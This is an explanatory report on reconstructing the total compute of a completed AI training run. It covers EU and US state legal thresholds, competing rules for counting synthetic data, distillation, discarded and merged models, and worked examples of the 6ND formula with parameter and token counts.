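# Reconstructing the Total Compute of a Completed AI Training Run

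## What training compute is and why it is worked out after a run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. For the largest models, the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers in the European Union and three US states use training compute to decide which models and companies must follow their rules on advanced AI. Chips and data centres don't display the total when training ends, so someone has to work it out from the size of the model and its data, from hardware records, or from traces such as invoices, chip inventories and electricity use.

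Training compute appeals to lawmakers because it gives a rough guide to what a model can do and developers can estimate it before training begins. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add two practical reasons in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). Outsiders can in principle check how much hardware a company used without seeing the model's design, and using a lot of compute is expensive, so a threshold falls mainly on companies with large resources. The researchers also concede that compute is becoming a rougher guide, because developers increasingly gain capability from text written by other models, from further training of existing models, and from letting models compute for longer when answering questions.

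### What happens during training

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer splits text into tokens, each roughly a word or part of one, and runs them through the model in batches. In the forward pass, the computer predicts each next token by combining the tokens with the parameters, almost entirely by multiplying large grids of numbers. It then compares the predictions with the real text. In the backward pass, it works back through the same calculation to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the error, and it adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass. The cycle repeats until the model has gone through its training data, which can contain dozens of trillions of tokens.

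This long first stage is pre-training. Afterwards, developers usually train the model further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or score its answers and adjust the parameters to make better answers more likely (reinforcement learning). Pre-training has historically taken most of the compute, but the later stages' share is growing. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20% for the later stages of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works through problems step by step. In models that send each token through only part of the network, only the parameters used for that token, called active parameters, add to the count.

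Nearly all of this work happens on accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do many multiplications at once. Makers rate them by peak speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). FLOP/s is a rate, like kilometres per hour, and is easily confused with FLOP, which is a total, like kilometres driven. NVIDIA's H100 chip peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP/s in a common number format. At that speed, one H100 would need about 317 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for its Llama 3.1 405B model would need about a week. Training usually takes two to four months because real chips run well below their peak and leading models use well over 10^25 FLOP.

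Peak speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Going from 32 bits to 16, or from 16 to 8, typically doubles the operations per second. The format doesn't change how many operations a given model and data set require, and the laws described below give 32-bit and 8-bit operations equal weight. But it matters a lot when estimating the total from the hardware. Someone who assumes 16-bit arithmetic when the developer used 8-bit will underestimate the peak speed by half and, other things equal, the total by half as well.

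### The legal thresholds

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets the Act's main threshold at 10^25 FLOP. If the cumulative compute used to train a general-purpose model exceeds this, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", on a par with the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider, meaning the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on safety duties. It may argue that its model is an exception, but the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

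The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a lower figure of 10^23 FLOP, which is not in the Act. The Commission treats training compute above this figure as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided the model can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. It chose the figure because training a model with a billion parameters on a large data set typically takes about that much compute. The guidelines do not bind providers, and the criterion has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose.

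The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold and is under pressure to do so. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 because they said the present threshold would capture older models that probably pose no systemic risk. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

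The three American laws define a frontier model in almost the same words: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended in 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. A frontier model is a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company that starts a training run of that size counts as a "frontier developer", even if it does not finish the run.

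| Law | Threshold | What follows from crossing it | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| EU, AI Act Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | The duties above, plus notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Same dates |
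| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | A transparency report for each new model and incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | As in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 operations | As in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also undergo a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

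"Large" in the state laws means annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. New York originally used compute for this second threshold too, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the amendment replaced it with revenue. The compute figure now matters somewhat less for a developer near 10^26 FLOP with modest revenue. The 10^26 threshold may also change, since California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend updates, according to the National Law Review.

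### What developers must record and hand over

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. Annex XI lists the contents, including the computational resources used for training (the Act's example is the number of floating-point operations), the training time, the model's design specifications and its known or estimated energy consumption. Providers of open-source models are exempt under certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk.

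The notification duty requires an earlier compute figure. The European Commission says a provider should estimate its cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts, because it has to plan and reserve the hardware by then anyway. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider notifies the Commission, giving the number to two significant figures and explaining how it reached it. If the estimate is lower, the provider should keep tracking its actual and expected compute use throughout training and for as long as the model is in service. A developer may therefore have a forecast, a running tally and a final total for the same model, and these may differ.

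Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a provider, but the Commission had no power to enforce providers' duties during the first year they applied. The Article 91 power took effect on 2 August 2026, along with powers to evaluate models and obtain access to them, order corrective measures, and impose fines, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

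These powers let the Commission obtain the developer's figures, but not measure the compute independently. Erben and colleagues point out that a regulator can check the numbers a provider discloses only against one another and against outside information. A provider that falsified them consistently could pass such a check, and verifying them directly would require the regulator or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware. There is also no standard method of calculation that would make two companies' figures comparable. The Commission could create one, since Article 53(5), reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, allows it to set out how providers should measure and calculate what they document.

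The state laws require less disclosure. California's transparency report must give a model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses, but not a compute total. New York and Illinois do not require the total in their versions of the report either. New York's disclosure statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, although the office that receives it may require further information. Under these laws, a company can therefore keep private the compute total that determines whether it is a frontier developer.

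### Who works out the total

The developer is best placed to work out a run's training compute. It knows the model's design and the number of tokens in each stage, it has logs from the accelerators, and the cost of the hardware gives it good reason to keep careful accounts. But its records need condensing before anyone else can use them. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages (how many chips took part, how well they performed, how long the run lasted) instead of a log for every chip.

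An auditor works with whatever part of those records the law or the developer makes available. The auditor might be a Commission official with documents requested under Article 91, or the independent auditor whom large developers in Illinois must hire from 2028. The Illinois auditor will have a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The audit covers compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks and public reports, so it is uncertain whether the auditor could obtain records such as the hardware logs of a training run.

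Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute only from public sources, such as technical papers, press releases and remarks about the size of a cluster. The research group Epoch AI uses these sources to keep a database of notable models. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI reports that the database had a compute figure for 44 of 70 notable base models from 2023. The database also lacks models that no company has announced. From this incomplete data, Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model it estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 under slower and faster growth.

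A reviewer who approved a training run in advance, at a stated size, needs the total to check whether the run stayed within that size. The reviewer could be a company's own safety committee or a public body, with as much access as the developer or as little as an outsider. Suppose the reviewer approved 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer used 4 × 10^25. Both numbers are above the EU's threshold and below the American one, so the legal position is the same either way, and it would stay the same if the estimate were wrong by a factor of two. But the run was a third larger than approved, and an estimate with that much error would not reveal it.

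Erben and colleagues appear to give two answers to whether anyone can know a finished run's total exactly. Their table of the points at which a developer might notify the Commission lists the uncertainty about compute as "very high" three to twelve months before training. The uncertainty shrinks as the developer settles the design, runs small experiments and commits the hardware, and the entry for completion is "Final compute usage with complete certainty". But at the end of their chapter on measurement, they stress that the available methods, whether based on the hardware or on the model's parameters, yield "only an approximation", because driver settings, software optimisations and the chips' instruction sets can all affect the count. They propose an allowed margin of error, which the Commission's guidelines have since set at 30%.

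The two statements are consistent if they concern different kinds of uncertainty. Before a run, nobody knows exactly how long it will last, how well the chips will perform or whether the plan will change. Those uncertainties are gone once the run ends, because the developer has a full history of what happened. But the developer still has to convert that history into a number of operations, using a formula, a rule about what to include and some assumptions about the hardware, and finishing the run doesn't remove the error in that conversion.

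## Which operations count toward the total

A company that trains a large model also uses its chips to try out designs, generate training text with other models, train versions it later abandons, and repeat work after hardware failures. Regulators, researchers and AI companies use different accounting rules to decide which of these operations count toward the model's total, and the choice of rule can change the total by far more than the 30% error that the European Commission allows.

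### The rules and the reasons for them

The European Commission defines training compute in two ways in the annex to its guidelines. For a model without systemic risk, training compute covers only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. To assess whether a model poses systemic risk, the provider must use a wider total, cumulative training compute, which as a general rule should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. A developer that checks one model against both the 10^23 and the 10^25 threshold may therefore get two totals. The wider definition comes from recital 111, one of the explanatory passages that precede the AI Act's articles. The recital lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The Commission adds a list of exclusions and warns that it may change the list as technology develops.

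Erben and colleagues, in their study for the JRC, extend the narrower idea. They count all computation that directly updates the parameters of the final model. When it is unclear whether a technique counts, they include its computation if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state, because those inputs are of little use for training any other model.

They illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the resulting position took about 10^11. A count of parameter updates alone would have missed more than 99% of the compute. To limit paperwork, the researchers propose letting developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it.

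The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, published its own recommendations in a 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. It recommends leaving out discarded versions of a model and calculations repeated to save memory. It also accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that these exclusions would let developers move much of a project's work into exempt categories. The first of their seven principles is to count all the compute a developer uses on a project. They make two exemptions, one for open resources that the developer obtained free from others and one for work done only to reduce risks to society. Developers would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that an auditor could check.

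The exemption for safety work is contentious. Casper and colleagues would exempt work such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, to avoid discouraging it. Erben and colleagues advise against any such exemption because safety techniques often add capability too. The Commission excludes tests such as model evaluations but includes anything that updates the parameters, so it would count the refusal training.

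California's SB 53 lists only the original training run and later modifications such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The full text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not mention synthetic data, distillation or discarded versions. Since the law only lists what the total "shall include", a regulator could argue for adding more. But the state's yearly review must aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify, which favours a short list.

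| Operations | Commission, cumulative total | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | In, with rejected samples | Out if other models could use the data | Not addressed | In |
| Generating public synthetic data | Out | Out if other models could use the data | Not addressed | Out if free and from others |
| Running a teacher model for distillation | In, under the general rule | In | Not addressed | In |
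| Training the teacher model | Out | Out | Not addressed | In, unless free and from others |
| Discarded branches | Out if only people learn from them | Out | Out | In |
| Recomputation to save memory | Out | Absent from their formula | Out | In |
| Models merged into one | In | In, with a shared base counted once | In if the developer trains them further together | In |

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that another model has written. Developers often generate far more than they need and keep only the best. The Commission requires providers to count the compute used to generate all of it, unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the top 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it could not have selected the 10 without the rest.

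Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. In a joint article with policy writers at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimates that generating data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, used compute equal to about 25% of the pre-training budget. They call phi-4 a relatively extreme example. They also note that models now build whole training environments, with tasks, tools and grading criteria, and filter and improve existing data. It is unclear how much of this counts as "synthetic data generation".

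Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. A developer can store the data and train several models on it, as with text written by people, so they regard generating it as making a data set and not as training. They also doubt that anyone could count this compute consistently. One developer might generate ten answers to get one good one and another might generate a hundred, and the finished data sets would look the same. Some data sets also draw on many models whose owners disclose nothing about compute, and UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, used 17 models.

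The argument about reuse is reasonable, but it conflicts with recital 111, as the researchers acknowledge. A provider that followed their rule when reporting to the Commission would leave out something the Act names. The counting problem is serious for a developer that bought the data or used another company's model, but much smaller for one that ran the generating model itself, since it can log every token. Under the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025), a developer that did not know how many samples the seller had rejected could make a reasonable estimate and document the method. The final annex has no special provision for this, only the general 30% margin and a request to document assumptions.

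The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it from other public data. That makes sense for a company that collects text from the web, but the exclusion also applies to the company that generated the data. For example, the AI company PleIAs and several universities generated *SYNTH*, a data set of almost 80 billion tokens, from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and released it openly, as they describe in *It's All Training* (2026). They report that models trained on it state facts with high precision despite using 10 to 140 times fewer training tokens. Under the Commission's rule, PleIAs does not have to count the generation of SYNTH for its own models. If it had kept the data private, it would have had to count all the operations used to generate it, even though those operations and the resulting models would be the same.

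Casper and colleagues anticipate this problem and suggest that regulators still count a resource if the same developer released it recently, for example in the six months before work on the model began. The Commission has not adopted such a time limit.

Some synthetic data is hard to classify under the JRC researchers' test. In *RODS* (2026), a system for training models to use software tools, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote new exercises while a 4-billion-parameter model was training. The exercises targeted tasks that the smaller model could only sometimes do, and they reached it about one training step, or 3.7 minutes, later. Training and data generation each took 448 GPU-hours, although generation took fewer operations. The exercises depended on the smaller model's current state, so generating them counts under the researchers' test. But another model could also train on them, which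 is the researchers' reason for excluding synthetic data. The Commission's rule depends only on whether the developer published the exercises.

Reinforcement learning is an easier case because the model trains on its own answers, which depend directly on its current state. Running a token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) therefore counts eight operations per parameter for each token in reinforcement learning, including prompt tokens. Counting only six would omit a quarter of that stage's compute.

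### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". For each token, the student usually trains on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the possible next tokens, which contain more information than the text alone. Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, run it over the student's training data, and train the student.

The formula in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a paper on small language models, covers two of these:

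C = 6 × N_s × D + 2 × N_t × D

Here N_s is the number of parameters in the student, N_t the number in the teacher, and D the number of tokens. A token that the student trains on twice counts twice. If the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student, running the teacher takes more operations than training the student. The full formula also has a term for any text the student generates during training, but none for training the teacher.

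Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run the teacher model but not the compute used to train it. The Commission also excludes training the teacher. It does not mention running the teacher in this context, but running it contributes to the student's capabilities, so it appears to count under the general rule.

Epoch AI and its co-authors argue that leaving out the teacher's compute hides much of what makes the student capable, because the teacher's training largely determines what the student can learn. They say current policies typically count only the student's training. Their example is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% as much training compute. In such a case, a regulator who uses compute as a rough guide to capability would badly underestimate the student by counting only its own training.

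Casper and colleagues make the same complaint about cost. They point out that when the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to train, it left out the cost of training R1, another DeepSeek model that V3 partly learned from. They would count a teacher model's training unless the developer had obtained the model free from someone else.

Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total creates two problems. Erben and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably measure how much of one model's compute turns into improvements in another. A single teacher can also train many students, so adding its full compute to each would count the same operations many times. Adding the full compute would also put a tiny student of a very large teacher over the threshold, even if the student had learned very little.

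The first version of New York's RAISE Act took another approach. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that it treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if its developer had spent more than $5 million on compute for the distillation. This avoided adding the teacher's and student's compute totals, since the student's status depended on the teacher's. The 2026 amendment removed the clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and California's law has no equivalent.

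Epoch AI's criticism is convincing as an argument about capability, but it doesn't show that the teacher's compute belongs in the student's total. Someone reconstructing a run can report the teacher's training compute on a separate line, so a regulator can see that a student with a modest total had a very large teacher.

### Abandoned, repeated and lost work

Developers often train several versions of a model and keep one. The Forum excludes the compute used to train the discarded versions because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues compare training these versions to general research, which also helps later models without being part of their training. The Commission excludes compute that helps a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data.

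Casper and colleagues reply that choosing the best of several versions is part of how a developer gets a good model. The Commission accepts similar reasoning for synthetic data, where it counts the 90 rejected samples because the developer needed them to find the best 10. A developer that trains ten full versions of a model and releases the best has also used the other nine to find it. The guidelines don't make clear whether choosing the best version is merely a lesson learnt by humans, and the answer could change the total tenfold. Counting every experiment is also a problem, because companies use the results of one experiment in many models. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable and rely on the itemised report to show it.

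Recomputation is less contentious. During the forward pass, a chip produces intermediate results that it will need again in the backward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the count from six operations per parameter and token to eight, an increase of a third. The Forum and the Commission both exclude recomputation, the Forum because it saves memory without making the model more capable. If it were counted, two developers could train identical models and get different totals only because one had chips with less memory.

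Casper and colleagues nevertheless list this exclusion among the Forum's loopholes, because they want to count the operations the hardware performed, not those the training needed in theory. Their approach helps an auditor who has only hardware records, in which recomputation may be hard to separate from other work. But the Forum's rule is a better guide to capability.

None of these rules expressly covers work that a developer repeats after a crash. During a long run, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. If a machine fails, training resumes from the last checkpoint, and the parameter updates made since then are lost. Those updates are not part of the final model, so the JRC researchers' rule would exclude them. The Commission's and the Forum's reasoning suggests excluding them too. Casper and colleagues would include them, since the developer did use the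 compute. SB 53 refers to "computing for the original training run", which could include or exclude them.

A well-managed run probably loses little work to failures, but the loss can be large. If a failure stops a very large cluster every 30 minutes and the developer saves a checkpoint every 10 minutes, each failure destroys five minutes of work on average, or a sixth of the cluster's work. Saving every two minutes would reduce the loss to about 3%.

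### Merged and inherited models

A developer can combine several trained models into one, for example by averaging their parameters. The Commission includes the compute used to train all the weights that went into the result. Erben and colleagues do the same but specify that a shared starting point counts only once. If a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a base model, then trains one copy with a further 10^24 FLOP and another with 2 × 10^24 and merges them, the total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding up all the compute used to train each copy would give 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, because it would count the base model twice.

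The researchers are less strict about models that start from existing parameters. In their example, a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a larger model that sends each token to only some of its parts. The ten totals add up to 10^26 FLOP, but the researchers suggest counting only the largest single total, 10^25, because the combined model mostly draws on capabilities that its parts already have. They admit that a developer could exploit this to hide compute, and say regulators should reconsider if that happens. The Commission's rule does not include this reduction.

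The Forum treats parts as one model if the developer trained them together. If the developer combined separately trained models and then trained the result further, they are one model and all the compute counts. A chatbot and a separate safety filter that were never trained together are two models, even if users always encounter them as one product.

Many companies also start from a model released by someone else. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters developed a model for legal and tax work from Qwen3.5-397B, an openly available model. The final training run lasted three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in GPU time. Under the Commission's counting rule, the new model's cumulative total includes the compute used to produce the Qwen weights, although separate rules determine when a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. Casper and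 colleagues would exclude the Qwen compute because Thomson Reuters got the model for free. SB 53 includes the original training run and does not specify who must have carried it out. To count the original compute, a company would have to rely on whatever the original developer had disclosed.

### One model, several totals

An invented example shows how much the rule can matter. A developer trains a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token. It has 100 billion parameters and trains on 12 trillion tokens:

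6 × (100 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Of those 12 trillion tokens, 2 trillion are synthetic. A private model with 200 billion parameters generated 20 trillion candidate tokens, and the developer kept a tenth of them. Ignoring the prompts, generating the candidates took:

2 × (200 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate the training text, because other models could train on the same text. Their total is 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The Commission would include that compute, which brings the total to 1.5 × 10^25. Better measurement cannot resolve this difference, because the totals would stay on opposite sides of the threshold even if the lower one were raised by 30% and the higher one reduced by 30%.

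The Commission's total depends mostly on the tokens the developer discarded. Counting only the 2 trillion tokens it kept would add 8 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Publishing the synthetic data would also keep the model below the threshold, by returning the total to about 7.2 × 10^24, assuming the exclusion for public data covers the discarded tokens too.

Distillation would change the result again. Suppose the private model generated no text and instead supplied probabilities for all 12 trillion training tokens. That would take 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would include this compute, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold, even though the private model used less compute than before.

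Suppose the developer in the original example had itself trained the private model on 15 trillion tokens, using 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Casper and colleagues would add this compute to the total, along with the compute used for any discarded branches.

| Rule | Total in the original example | Records needed to reconstruct it |
|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Parameters and tokens for every training stage; logs of data generated to suit the model's current state; chip numbers, training time and utilisation for a second estimate |
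| Frontier Model Forum | 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, if synthetic data is outside its rule | Parameters and tokens for every stage; a history of which branches and components became part of the final model |
| SB 53 | 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP on a narrow reading | The original run and every later modification, including who made it |
| Commission, cumulative total | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Parameters and tokens for every stage; the size of each generating model; all tokens generated, including rejected ones; whether each data set is public; the compute behind any inherited weights |
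| Casper and colleagues | At least 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | All of the above; the training of teachers and generating models; discarded branches and repeated work; purchases from other companies; the source of each free resource and a reason for each exemption |

Anyone who reconstructs a run therefore has to state the counting rule with the total, as in "1.5 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's cumulative rule," so that another person can check it. Likewise, a reviewer who approves a run of a certain size has to specify whether synthetic data counts. Otherwise, the developer in this example could correctly report either 7.2 × 10^24 or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

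Public estimates also need to be checked for which operations they include. Epoch AI counts pre-training and post-training compute but not synthetic data generation, so its method would put this model's total at 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Comparing that figure directly with the EU threshold would suggest that the developer had no reason to notify the Commission.

A developer can recover the number of parameters from the finished model, and can usually recount the training tokens if it still has the data. But it cannot count the 18 trillion rejected tokens from either. Unless the developer logged those tokens when it generated them, an auditor would have to estimate their compute, more than 7 × 10^24 FLOP and almost half of the Commission's total, from hardware records or from the developer's recollection of how much it discarded.

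## Counting operations from parameters and tokens

Someone who knows how many parameters a model has and how many tokens it trained on can estimate its training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, counting a token again each time the model trains on it. The formula comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), who used it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* to study how models improve as they grow. According to *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, Epoch AI prefers an operation count to a hardware estimate when it has enough information, because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess about utilisation.

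### Where the six comes from

Almost all large language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer consists mainly of matrices, which are large grids of parameters. The computer represents the token as a list of numbers and multiplies the list by one matrix after another. For each parameter, it does one multiplication and adds the product to a running sum, so the forward pass of a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token.

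Chips usually do the multiplication and the addition in a single instruction, and some software counts the pair as one operation. Chip makers count it as two when they state peak speed, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* uses the same convention. Mixing the two conventions makes the result wrong by a factor of two.

The backward pass requires two calculations for each matrix. One finds how the error would change if each parameter changed, which the developer needs in order to adjust the parameters. The other finds how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which the computer needs in order to continue to the layer before. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the total per token is:

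2N + 2N + 2N = 6N

Multiplying 6N operations per token by D tokens gives 6ND. Updating the parameters takes a few more operations per parameter, but this happens only once per training step, and a step can cover millions of tokens, so the estimate can safely omit these operations.

### Finding the number of parameters

After a run, the simplest source for N is the final checkpoint, which contains every matrix. The model's configuration file provides a second count, because it lists the dimensions that determine each matrix's size. For example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, lists these dimensions for Llama 3.1 405B: 126 layers, a width of 16,384 (the length of the list that represents each token), an inner width of 53,248 in the feed-forward part of each layer, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

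| Part of the model | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices, per layer | 2 × 16,384² + 2 × 16,384 × 1,024 | 0.57 billion |
| Feed-forward matrices, per layer | 3 × 16,384 × 53,248 | 2.62 billion |
| All 126 layers | 126 × 3.19 billion | 401.6 billion |
| Input and output token tables | 2 × 128,000 × 16,384 | 4.2 billion |
| Total | | 405.8 billion |

The result agrees with the model's name. A common cause of larger disagreements between the configuration file and the checkpoint is that checkpoints saved during training also hold values that the training software uses to adjust the parameters. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two extra values per parameter, so counting every number in the file would give three times the true N.

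You also can't tell from the final checkpoint whether the model changed size during training. Some developers remove parameters late in training or add layers partway through. In that case, the operation count is the sum of a separate term for each stage, 6 × N₁ × D₁ + 6 × N₂ × D₂ and so on, with each N taken from a checkpoint of that stage.

#### Embeddings

The input token table, or embedding, stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Looking up a list takes no arithmetic, so Epoch AI assigns it zero FLOP. Scoring every possible next token does require multiplying by the output table. The most accurate N therefore excludes the input table and includes the output table. If a model uses one table for both purposes, that table counts once.

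Published definitions of the parameter count differ. Kaplan and colleagues leave out both the input and output embedding tables, as does *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025), while the European Commission uses the total number of parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B, the choice changes the result by about 1%. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same vocabulary, the Commission's definition gives a figure about 7% too high and Kaplan's about 7% too low.

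#### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. If the model has E equally large experts per layer and uses k of them for each token, the number of active parameters is:

N_active = N_shared + (k / E) × N_experts

N_shared covers the parameters that every token uses, and N_experts covers all the experts together. The formula for training compute becomes 6 × N_active × D. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a guide to compute accounting. Using the total parameter count would make the compute estimate about 18 times too high. The configuration file normally gives only the final values of k and E, so an auditor should ask whether the developer changed them during training.

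Erben and colleagues apply the same principle when developers set half of the parameters to zero so that chips can skip them: they count only the other half. They also suggest that the coefficient could fall from 6 to 0.16 for BitNet, a design that stores each parameter in about one bit. But they get 0.16 by dividing 6 by 38.3, the factor by which BitNet's simpler arithmetic reduces energy use, rather than the number of operations. The Commission counts operations equally at every precision, so a provider could not use this lower coefficient to estimate compute under the AI Act.

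#### Frozen parameters

Developers who add an ability to an existing model often freeze some of its parameters, leaving them unchanged. The computer doesn't have to calculate how to adjust these parameters, which saves two of the six operations, so Erben and colleagues count four operations per frozen parameter per token.

The derivation shows that four operations per parameter is right for the frozen part only if the error has to pass back through it to reach parameters that are still being trained. For example, Meta trained an encoder and an adapter that convert speech into inputs for Llama 3, and left the language model unchanged. The language model comes after the adapter, so the error has to pass back through the language model, and the count is four operations per parameter. If the frozen part comes before everything being trained, it needs only a forward pass, at two operations per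 parameter.

### Finding the number of tokens

The number of tokens is harder to recover because the finished model does not contain it. The usual source is the training log:

D = tokens per batch × number of steps

Kaplan and colleagues trained most of their models for 250,000 steps on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens in total. Their data set had only 23 billion tokens, so the models went through it almost six times. Using the size of the data set as D would underestimate the compute by a factor of almost six.

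The Commission's guidelines include a more extreme case, an unnamed model with 2.6 billion parameters that trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. The Commission counts all 10 trillion tokens and gets 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, above its 10^23 criterion for a general-purpose model. Counting each token once would give less than 10^21 FLOP.

"Batch size" can also be ambiguous. In a large cluster, several groups of chips each process part of a batch, and a log may record the size for only one group. For one stage of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta reports 64 groups, 32 sequences per group and 8,192 tokens per sequence, which multiply to 16.8 million tokens per step. Leaving out the number of groups would make D 64 times too small. Meta rounds the batch to "16M", where M evidently means 1,048,576, so reading it as exactly 16 million would undercount the tokens by almost 5%.

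Developers often increase the batch size during training, so each period needs its own token count. Suppose a run has 200,000 steps of 4 million tokens and then 800,000 steps of 16 million. The total is 13.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the final batch size by all 1 million steps gives 16 trillion, which is 18% too high.

After a crash, the step counter usually goes back to the last checkpoint along with the model. If the developer repeats 40,000 steps of a million-step run, the counter still ends at one million, but the cluster has done 1,040,000 steps. The counter is the better source for a rule that covers only updates to the final model, but counting the lost work as well requires the full log.

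The most direct evidence is a record from the data loader, the program that feeds text to the model. It can show which texts the model received, in which order and how often. It may also include batches that the loader fetched before a crash but the model never processed. Counts can also disagree because developers sometimes use blank tokens to fill short sequences. The chips process these like any others, and multiplying batch size by steps includes them, but counting the text itself does not.

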